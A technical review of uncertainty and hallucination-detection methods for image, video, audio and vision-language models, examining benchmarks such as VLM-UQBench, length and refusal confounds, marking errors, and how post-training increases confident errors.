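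Removing the most uncertain images lowers recall because some classes produce more of them than others, so the mix of classes changes. The images with the lowest uncertainty scores looked like typical examples of their class, so a correct but unusual image might get a high uncertainty score.

With the usual settings, the score needs 250 runs of the network in addition to the 50 that produce the image. A version with one extra image and half the steps needs only 25 extra runs. On another model, ADM, this version lowered the FID from 11.31 to 10.36, and the full method lowered it to 10.14. Holding the noise fixed also requires care with hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* describes an earlier finding that Stable Diffusion doesn't produce exactly the same image from the same prompt and seed on different GPUs.

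The method relies on CLIP, so it is limited to natural images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that methods for images usually don't transfer directly to text diffusion models, because the intermediate states of those models are discrete tokens.

### Grading with CLIP and CLAP

UMPIRE's results on generated images, like EMoE's on English prompts, depend on what the CLIP score measures. Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE, which combines the spread of embeddings with the model's probabilities, on NExT-GPT and AnyGPT, two models that can produce several modalities. The models generated images from COCO captions and sounds from AudioCaps captions. Such outputs are not simply right or wrong, so the researchers correlated the uncertainty scores with CLIP scores for images and with scores from CLAP, the audio-text counterpart of CLIP, for sounds. UMPIRE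 had the strongest correlation with low quality for both models and both kinds of output, and on images it also beat PUNC.

These tests are partly circular, because CLIP and CLAP scores measure agreement between two modalities, and whether such agreement is evidence of truth is part of what is in question. The scores can't establish that an image is right. In tests by Saito and colleagues, image-text similarity models were close to chance at recognising false captions. If a prompt asks for three dogs and the model confidently draws four every time, the uncertainty is low and the CLIP score may well be high. If it is, the wrong image counts as evidence that the uncertainty score works.

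Generators and CLIP may also have learned the same associations from captioned pictures on the web. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, asked a video model for Jeff Einstein walking on a beach and got a video of Albert Einstein. A model that compares the word "Einstein" with the picture might still score the match fairly high.

CLIP scores also vary with the type of prompt. A prompt about a red bus may get a higher score than one about a quiet afternoon even if both images are faithful. CLIP and uncertainty scores can therefore correlate across prompts because both depend on the type of prompt. Berry and colleagues also use two other automatic measures, one for how attractive the images are and one trained to predict human preferences. Both fall as EMoE's uncertainty rises, which makes it less likely that the trend is specific to CLIP, but neither tests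 whether the image gets the details of the prompt right. To test this, researchers could ask people simple questions about each image, such as how many dogs it shows, and compute the uncertainty score's AUROC against their answers.

There is even less evidence on sound. *Robust Training of Singing Voice Synthesis Using Prior and Posterior Uncertainty* (2025) notes that one common approach, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, gives unstable or excessive values on long audio sequences. It uses uncertainty to improve training, not to flag bad recordings. For speech, one could transcribe the output and compare the transcript with the requested text, as PUNC does with captions. This would catch a wrong word but not a wrong tone of voice, and a transcription error would look like an error in the generated speech.

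### Splitting the uncertainty of a video

Research on video is also recent and sparse. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the field as largely unexplored. It notes that existing video models can't provide confidence estimates and that running several models for each video takes too much compute.

Mei and colleagues propose S-QUBED, which tries to separate a vague prompt from a model's lack of knowledge. A language model first writes ten more detailed versions of the prompt. "A cat doing something" might become a cat jumping, eating or meowing at a door. The video model then makes ten videos from each version. S-QUBED adds two entropies:

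$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(Z \mid \ell) + h(V \mid Z)$$

Here ℓ is the original prompt, *Z* the detailed prompt and *V* the video. The first term measures how much the detailed prompts differ, and the second measures how much videos from the same detailed prompt differ. S-QUBED treats the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. To estimate each term, it turns the prompts or videos into embeddings and fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere.

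The formula isn't generally true. Suppose there are four equally likely detailed prompts and the video model makes the same video for all of them. The videos have an entropy of zero, but the formula gives ln 4 = 1.386. The right-hand side is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video, which equals the entropy of the video only if one can always tell from the video which detailed prompt produced it. The total will be too high for a model that ignores its prompts, though the difference may be small for one that follows them closely. The correct split is the one used for altered copies of an input. Adding the terms also raises a problem of scale, because one comes from text embeddings and the other from video embeddings.

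It is also doubtful that the second term measures missing knowledge. Even a detailed prompt doesn't specify the camera angle or the colour of the sofa, so a well-informed model can produce varied videos. And if a model shows Albert Einstein whenever the prompt asks for Jeff Einstein, its videos may hardly vary even though it lacks the relevant knowledge.

To test S-QUBED, Mei and colleagues needed a measure of accuracy. They took ten prompts from the Panda-70M dataset, ranked them by vagueness, and compared the ranking with four measures of how closely the generated videos matched the real ones. They chose CLIP similarity because it was the only measure that fell significantly as the prompts became vaguer. But it compares the generated video with the real one rather than with the prompt, and the real video is only one of many that would fit a vague prompt. If the real video shows a cat meowing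 at a door, a generated video of a cat jumping fits the prompt "a cat doing something" but still gets a lower score.

The validation favours the method. The researchers chose a measure of accuracy because it falls with vagueness, then used it to show that accuracy falls as a score that includes vagueness rises. This correlation was significant at the 99% level on Panda-70M. On VidGen-1M, whose prompts are more detailed, it reached only 89.9%, short of the usual 95%. When the researchers tested the aleatoric and epistemic terms separately on both datasets, only the epistemic term on Panda-70M passed 95%, at 98.3%. The other three results were between 91.7% and 94.5%.

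All these tests used one video model, Cosmos-Predict2. At 100 videos per prompt, S-QUBED also costs far more than most users could afford.

### When several different videos are acceptable

Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, examined a case where variation is welcome. They wrote captions for 250 modern artworks and had the model Wan2.1 make four videos from each caption, without access to the artwork. The spread of the videos' embeddings identified the quarter of artworks with the most varied interpretations, as judged by a vision-language model, with an AUROC of 0.79.

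The spread didn't predict whether the videos resembled the original. The videos came reasonably close to it for 97 of the 153 artworks with a high spread (63%) and 60 of the 97 with a low spread (62%). Rejecting the high-spread videos would therefore have removed much of the variety while barely improving fidelity.

Roy and colleagues also point out that a single number can't describe how four videos differ. The same average distance can come from three similar videos and one outlier, or from two pairs of similar videos. A system might discard the outlier in the first case and offer the user a choice in the second. Their method identified the arrangement with 98% accuracy on artificial sets of embeddings with known arrangements. But using these details predicted how much the interpretations of the real videos differed no better than using average distance alone.

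### Checking against an input or a real recording

Checking is easier when the task restricts the output. If a user supplies a photograph and asks for a video of it, the objects in the video should match those in the photograph. *HALLELUAI* (2026) has a multimodal language model list the objects in the photograph, look for inconsistencies in sampled video frames and rate their severity from 0 to 10. The model also checks for new objects and separates those that enter the frame or are revealed by camera movement from those that appear out of nowhere. Because this method checks the video against the photograph, it can detect a dog that turns into a cat, but not movement that fits the photograph and differs from what actually happened.

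*FixAnything* (2026) uses a video model to repair images of 3D scenes and compares its output with real photographs from the same viewpoint. The researchers ran the model with five seeds and measured how much each pixel varied. The quarter of pixels that varied least had an average quality of 25.7 decibels on a standard measure of reconstruction error, compared with 14.4 for the quarter that varied most, which means the latter had roughly thirteen times as much squared error. Pixel differences are useful here because the scene and viewpoint leave only one right answer for each pixel. The model has to fill in areas that the input photographs don't show, so *FixAnything* counts invented content as a failure only when it contradicts those photographs.

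In robotics, recordings can also be used to check a video model's predictions of what a robot's camera will show after a given movement. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings to train a method called C3. A small network takes the video model's internal state as input and predicts, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. If the network predicts 0.8, its penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when that part is accurate and 0.8² = 0.64 when it isn't. On average, this penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so training pushes the network towards accurate probabilities. C3 shows users which parts of each frame are unreliable without generating several videos to measure how much they differ.

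C3's confidence can be tested more firmly than that of the methods graded by CLIP, because it refers to error measured against a real recording. However, C3 needs many such recordings, and a small error in the compressed video may matter more in some places than in others. For example, a few wrong pixels can determine whether the video shows the robot grasping a cup. Mei and colleagues report good calibration on test recordings and in experiments with a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, but *Robotic Video World Models* says that such methods guarantee calibration only for inputs like the training data.

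## How well do the scores detect uncertain inputs and errors?

Detecting an uncertain input is a different task from detecting a wrong answer, because a model can guess correctly what a blurred photograph shows or misread a sharp one. Researchers use the same scores for both tasks. Wang and colleagues study both on nine vision-language models with their benchmark, VLM-UQBench, which separates uncertainty in the image, in the question and in the fit between them.

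### What the benchmark contains

The labelled items come from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. For each item, five annotators had marked reasons why people's answers might differ. Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four sets, and three experts then removed items that were faulty or unclear.

| Set | What the annotators said | Items |
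|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one blamed the image, and no problem with the question got more than two votes | 150 |
| Image | At least four said the image was poor | 150 |
| Text | At least three said the question was invalid or subjective | 150 |
| Cross-modal | All five said the question was ambiguous, or all five said the answer wasn't in the image | 122 |

On these 572 items, AUROC is the probability that a random item from one of the uncertain sets gets a higher score than a random clean one. It does not depend on whether the model answers correctly.

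To study errors, the researchers used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each scene comes with a scene graph, a list of every object with its colour, size, material, shape and position relative to the others, so a program can compute the right answer to a question about the scene. The researchers generated 600 questions, checked them against the scene graphs and dropped 138 that were wrong or ambiguous. They then altered the inputs in 15 ways, such as blurring the image, misspelling the question or hiding the part of the picture it asks about.

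### Which uncertain inputs do the scores detect?

Each model gave one greedy answer and ten sampled answers per item. These are semantic entropy's AUROCs for four of the nine models:

| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

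Cross-modal uncertainty was the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models. Nearly all the items in that set are ambiguous questions, such as one about "this" when the picture shows several objects. A model may name the same object in every sample, which would keep the entropy low.

Sampling multiple answers wasn't always necessary. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of the single greedy answer gave AUROCs of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.82, almost the same as those from semantic entropy.

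The 95% intervals extend 0.04 to 0.07 on either side of these figures, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels depend on the annotators' subjective judgements and that the models may have seen the items in training. In a larger set chosen by the same rule as the clean one, 21.4% of people's answers were "unanswerable", so a model may not be able to answer every clean item. The test also compares each uncertain set only with clean items, so even if a score detects both blurred photographs and vague questions, a user may not know from it whether to retake the photograph or rephrase the question.

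### Methods designed for images

BICR, the probe trained with black images, had an AUROC of 0.90 on the image set and 0.89 on the text set for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.54 on the cross-modal set. Without the black-image penalty, the probe's AUROC still fell from 0.86 to 0.51, so the penalty doesn't seem to be the cause. The cause may be the training questions. Wang and colleagues trained the probe on 430 CLEVR questions with verified answers, which probably included no ambiguous ones. But the same procedure gave an AUROC of 0.80 on the cross-modal set for Gemma 4 12B, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B the probe was close to chance on all three sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had trained theirs on 20,000 questions, so these results are better evidence of how BICR transfers from a small, artificial training set than of how well the method can perform.

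VAUQ, which hides the parts of the image that the model attends to most, had an AUROC only about 0.02 higher than the entropy of the unaltered answer on each of the three sets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Gemma 4 12B's image set, it raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87, but hiding random parts of the image gave 0.85.

VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the image and rewords the question, did worse than ordinary semantic entropy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models and three kinds of uncertainty. Both methods sampled five answers with the same settings and used the same model to group them. Most of the gaps were below 0.05, but on Gemini 3.8 Flash's image set the AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.59.

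Zhang and colleagues, who introduced VL-Uncertainty, found it clearly better than semantic entropy, and Ta and colleagues found the two equal on A-OKVQA. The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers and measured how often the method's flags were right at a fixed threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to detect uncertain inputs and measured AUROC. An extra blur of about one pixel may hardly change a photograph that is already unreadable. Rewording can make the answers to a clean item vary more or make a vague question clearer, and either effect would lower the AUROC on this benchmark.

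### Does the score rise when the input gets worse?

Wang and colleagues also compared scores before and after they altered an input. The uncertainty reflection rate (URR) is the share of pairs in which the score went up:

$$\mathrm{URR} = \frac{\text{pairs with a higher score after the change}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Scores based on sampling also vary by chance. To measure this, the researchers split the ten answers to an unaltered input in half and compared the two halves' scores. The second half scored higher 45% to 48% of the time, slightly below 50% because ties don't count as higher.

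They then tested three scores that need only the sampled text on every combination of model, dataset and type of change. URR was clearly above this chance level in 117 of 168 combinations for changes to the image, 61 of 120 for changes to the question, and 16 of 40 for changes to how well the image and question match. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, URR was 0.80 when random noise was added to the image or the question was reworded to ask for an opinion, but only 0.55 when GPT-4o made the question ambiguous.

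The last result may be due to the rewordings, which nobody checked for ambiguity. The researchers therefore used the scene graphs to make ambiguous questions. For example, if a scene contains a yellow metal object and another metal object of a different shape, removing "yellow" from "What shape is the yellow metal object?" gives the question two answers instead of one. On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, making a question ambiguous this way raised URR by 0.28 more than an edit that kept the answer unique. So the scores can respond to ambiguity when it is strong enough.

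Gemini 3.1 Pro often responded to this kind of ambiguity by naming more than one matching object. On questions about an object's properties, 79% of its samples did so after the edit, compared with 3% before. The model's uncertainty scores tended to rise, even though listing both shapes is arguably the best possible answer.

Harmless edits, such as trimming the edges of an image or changing the punctuation of a question, left URR within 0.02 of chance, so the scores don't rise every time the input changes.

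### Does it rise when the answer becomes wrong?

The changes caused many errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.0% of the questions about an object's properties correctly. When the researchers turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, 40.9% of all its answers to these questions changed from right to wrong.

The hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC) measures whether the score rises more in those cases than in others. It is the correlation between the change in score and whether a right answer turned wrong:

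$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{\overline{\Delta U}_1 - \overline{\Delta U}_0}{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta U}_1$ is the average change in score over the $n_1$ pairs in which a right answer turned wrong, $\overline{\Delta U}_0$ is the average over the other $n_0$ pairs, *s* is the standard deviation of all the changes, and *n* is the total number of pairs. HCC is zero if the score rises equally in both groups.

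HCC also depends on how common the errors are. If the two averages differ by one standard deviation, HCC is 0.5 when half the answers turn wrong, 0.3 when a tenth do and 0.1 when one in a hundred does. A low HCC may therefore mean only that a change caused few errors. About a third of the 1,902 combinations that Wang and colleagues examined had fewer than ten errors.

HCC was significantly above zero in 693 of these combinations and significantly below zero in 115. AUROC is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are. Among answers that were right at first, the change in score separated those that turned wrong from those that stayed right with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

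The score of the altered input alone did better, with a median of 0.69, probably because many of the answers that turned wrong were already uncertain before the alteration. Suppose one question's score rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and its answer turns wrong, while another's rises from 0 to 0.3 and its answer stays right. Only the final score correctly ranks the first question as riskier, because the second question's score changed more. In practice, a system usually receives only the degraded photograph, so 0.69 is the more useful figure.

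Some of the apparent errors were unfinished answers. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 80% of the answers that turned wrong had reached the output limit. Without them, the median AUROC of the score change fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance level.

### How much of the signal is answer length?

On Gemma 4 12B, simply counting the words in the answer separated the blurred photographs from the clean set better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.77.

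Refusals explain much of this. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the questions in the image set but only 3% of those in the clean set, and a refusal explaining that the picture is too blurred is longer than an answer such as "tomato soup". Users learn nothing new from a detector that picks out these refusals, because they can already see from the response that the model can't answer.

The table shows the results for the image set. The last column gives the best of four sampling-based scores after Wang and colleagues controlled for answer length. They tried both comparing only answers of the same length and subtracting the score's trend with length, and kept the lower of the two AUROCs.

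| Model | Refusals | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Length mattered most for models that often refuse. On the text set, the best score stayed at 0.72 or above for all nine models after controlling for length, so length alone can't explain the results.

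The AUROC of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain because it depends on which answer length is controlled for. The researchers cut every answer to 20 tokens before scoring it, and controlling for the full length instead gave an AUROC of 0.66. The cut also shortened most of the open models' answers, so there was little variation in length to control for.

Refusals can also lower semantic entropy. If ten sampled answers are all that the picture is too blurred, they share a meaning and the entropy is zero, even though the input is very uncertain. This may be why adding "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt helped on Gemma 4 12B's image set. The model refused less often, and the best score's AUROC rose to 0.88, above the 0.82 for length. However, the instruction lowered the best cross-modal score by 0.06 or 0.07 on all four models in that test.

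The same instruction had an even larger effect on a score obtained by asking the model whether its answer is true. For Gemma 4 12B, that score's AUROC on the image set rose from 0.29 to 0.79. A refusal such as "The image is too blurred to read" is a true statement, so the model can correctly label it as true.

Studies of text models have also checked whether response length confounds the scores. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Length can therefore be a real sign of error, and a score that follows length isn't necessarily flawed. Comparing equally correct answers shows whether a score depends on length itself. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score based on a single answer. For a Llama model, the score's correlation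 with length on PopQA questions shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some dependence on length remained.

### Why does one method get such different results?

Semantic entropy appears in most of these studies, so it can show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | What it tried to detect | Answers sampled | AUROC of semantic entropy |
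|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Wrong answers to text questions | 10 | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | Wrong answers to text questions | 5 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Lau and colleagues | Wrong answers about images, sound and video | 50 | 0.79 |
| Ta and colleagues | Wrong answers about images (A-OKVQA) | 10 | 0.72 |
| *VIHD* | Wrong answers about radiology images | 10 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, main test | Uncertain inputs | 10 | 0.66–0.89 |
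| Wang and colleagues, comparison with VL-Uncertainty | Uncertain inputs | 5 | 0.50–0.77 |

The last two rows use the same items and several of the same models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the image set, semantic entropy scored 0.85 in the main test and 0.65 in the comparison. This gap of 0.2 between two implementations of one method is larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. The main test used more answers, weighted them by their probabilities and grouped them with a different model. With five answers, a score based only on the number of answers in each group can take just seven values, so many inputs tie.

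OpenHalDet, the text benchmark by Li and colleagues, avoids some of these differences by giving every detector the same responses and the same correctness labels. These are the average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
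| Model judges its own answer | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Farquhar and colleagues found nearly the reverse order, with semantic entropy first and a trained classifier last. The newer classifier learned from labelled examples of the same dataset it was tested on. Developers may not have such examples. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' tests, OpenHalDet includes multiple-choice questions and gives models the kind of passages those tests left out, so fewer of its errors may be the confabulations that semantic entropy is meant to catch.

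On arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored about 0.51 for both Llama models, barely above chance. One possible reason is that two worked solutions rarely entail each other in full, even when they reach the same result.

No type of detector was consistently best. For Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that need only text averaged 0.661, those that use probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that use internal states averaged 0.659. Individual detectors in the last group ranged from 0.567 to 0.755, so access to a model's internal states helps little unless the detector uses them well.

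*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 responses from four text models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by self-consistency at 0.638. Semantic entropy ranked right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. However, these AUROCs pool three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37. If the right answers came mostly from an area where wording varies a lot, a score could rank them as more uncertain overall without doing so within any one area.

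Performance can also vary between application areas within one study. *HALP* (2026) predicts a vision-language model's hallucinations before the model generates any text. The AUROC of one version ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 across eight areas and was lowest where hallucinations were most common.

### When the marking is wrong

All the AUROCs for error detection depend on a person or, more often, software marking the answers right or wrong, and this marking can be badly wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 98.7% of the CLEVR counting questions correctly by the rules that Wang and colleagues used, which treat "three" and "3" as the same. A simpler program that looked for the exact reference text inside the answer would have marked 12.7% correct. Wang and colleagues haven't checked their rules against human judgements.

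*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that how marking errors affect AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Suppose half the answers are right and the marker misjudges a random 10% of all answers. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 will then appear to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 will appear to have 0.66, so both look worse but their order stays the same.

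Marking errors that are related to the score are more harmful. For example, if four answers are right and four are wrong, with two short and two long answers in each group, length does not predict correctness and its AUROC is 0.5. If the marker rejects the two long right answers because they contain more words than the reference, two short answers are marked right, and four long and two short ones are marked wrong. Of the twelve pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong, the wrong answer is longer in eight and the two are tied in four, so length appears to have an AUROC of 0.83.

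Santilli and colleagues found this bias in real evaluations when they compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of marking answers. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, tended to give long answers low marks. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when word overlap or embedding similarity determined correctness, but it came last when a language model marked the answers. The ranking of the genuine uncertainty methods also changed. The older marking methods can favour scores such as the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer.

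Language models agreed best with human markers in that study, but their labels depend on what the prompt asks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers to text questions. They distinguish between an answer that the reference fully supports and an answer that contains nothing false. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris, on the Seine", the added detail is true but not in the reference, so a marker that demands full support will call the answer a hallucination. For most combinations of marking model and answering model, asking about factual correctness instead produced labels that agreed better with the human ones and rejected fewer right answers. Since longer answers have more room for true additions, the stricter prompt could favour length-sensitive scores, as word overlap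 does.

A marking model may also make the same mistakes as the detector it is used to test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several kinds of marking error, each affecting 15% of the labels. Labels from a language model made detectors based on language models look better than they were, while random errors made detectors look worse. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that its comparison of methods hardly depended on which language model did the marking, though this doesn't rule out a bias that all the marking models share.

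Studies disagree about how to count refusals. Li and colleagues leave them out, while *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers. For a model like Gemma 4 12B, leaving refusals out would discard 71% of the answers in the image set. Grouping them with correct answers would improve a detector's measured performance if it gave them low uncertainty scores, but the same scores would count against it on VLM-UQBench.

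Comparing a marker's judgments with people's can guard against bias, but only if the sample is large enough to reveal it. The GPT-4 marker in *HALP* agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. The remaining disagreements, about six, are too few to tell whether the marker and experts disagree mainly on long answers.

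## Why can agreement and low entropy accompany a false answer?

Entropy is the same whether the favoured answer is true or false, as in the example of Australia's capital. Measuring distances between the answers doesn't help either, since the distance between "pouch" and "bag" is the same whatever the picture shows.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes this argument by comparing a model's distribution $p_M$ with that of a stronger model, $p_O$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

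$$D_{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O) = H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)$$

where $H(p_M, p_O)$, the cross-entropy, measures how improbable the model's outputs are according to the stronger model. Only the entropy $H(p_M)$ can come from the model alone. Suppose the first model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325. If the stronger model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 2.38, although the first model's entropy hasn't changed. The stronger model can be wrong too, so even the divergence measures disagreement, not truth.

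Entropy can detect errors only if a model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right. This is often a fair assumption, because most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones, and a model that is guessing may give any of them. But a model that has learned a falsehood can give the same wrong answer each time, which produces low entropy.

### How often do models repeat an error?

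*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted consistent errors in text models, defined as wrong greedy answers that matched all 15 sampled answers in meaning. It tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be consistent ones, which sampling can't reveal.

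Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors found each kind of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC ranges across the models and both datasets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
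| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus another model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy near zero. The classifier's result is more informative because it means the model's internal state contains evidence about correctness that the samples don't show, though extracting it takes labelled examples. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of these errors would probably have varied at a temperature of 1.

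Repetition is also common at a temperature of 1. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the older model GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Selecting the high-agreement cases therefore raised the majority answer's accuracy only from 48% to 52%. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with errors in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

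A model may even repeat an error on a question it can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a new setting. In one setting, a child wanted help with a school project. In another, two students were talking, and the text contained a few spelling mistakes. The new setting made some of the answers wrong. The researchers counted an answer as certain if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain by this definition, whether the researchers measured certainty by semantic entropy, by the first token's probability or by that token's lead over the next most likely one.

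These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with about 4% for random selections of the model's errors. Resampling the child's version might only repeat the wrong answer, but rewording the question could expose the error, because the model answers the plain question correctly.

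In a long response, later errors can have lower entropy than earlier ones because they follow from them. If a biography names the wrong university, the next sentence may name a professor who taught there, and the model may be quite certain of that name given the earlier mistake. Chakrabarti checked claims in long responses by Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run, and the claims that followed were almost four times as common. The comparison leaves out supported claims, so it doesn't show how much worse semantic entropy was at finding the later errors.

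Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, meaning that their accuracy falls faster within a response. On one benchmark, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. The largest model had a much greater relative increase but was still far more accurate at the end.

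### What does post-training do to entropy?

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each. The post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061 each, 10 to 35 times as many as their own base models.

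Post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, so those multiples overstate the effect on someone who trusts only confident answers. The share of errors among answers above the 0.95 threshold rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. The exact counts are also uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, Huang and colleagues report a rise from 50 to 1,768 confident errors in one table and from 92 to 924 in another, which is at least a tenfold increase in both. Accuracy rises after post-training in one of these tables and falls in the other.

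Some of the increase comes from the chat format. When the researchers removed the chat formatting from the questions, the post-trained Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model.

Published intermediate versions of Tülu 3, a model based on Llama, were tested to see which stage of post-training had the most effect. The number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check. The average entropy of the first token fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9.

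Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to the loss used for preference training, $-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favours a wider gap, even on facts the model never learned. Limiting the gap reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 1,591 after one pass through the training data and from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight, so the limit matters mainly in long training. Both tests started from a model that had already been through post-training, so they don't show how much of the original increase a limit would have prevented.

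Confident errors often persisted when the models were resampled. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. At a temperature of 1, which both Farquhar et al. and Ta et al. used, the figures were only 44.1% and 49.5%.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. They don't state which answers these figures cover, but the 0.51 probably covers only answers above the 0.95 threshold. When they restricted another test to such answers, agreement among ten samples had similar AUROCs, 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. If the 0.78 covers all the base models' answers, part of the drop comes from comparing different sets of answers.

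Results are usually higher when the test includes all answers, not just confident ones. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tested the same post-trained Mistral-7B on the same two datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on PopQA. But for Qwen2.5-7B it scored only 0.53 on PopQA, so it can be close to chance even on all answers.

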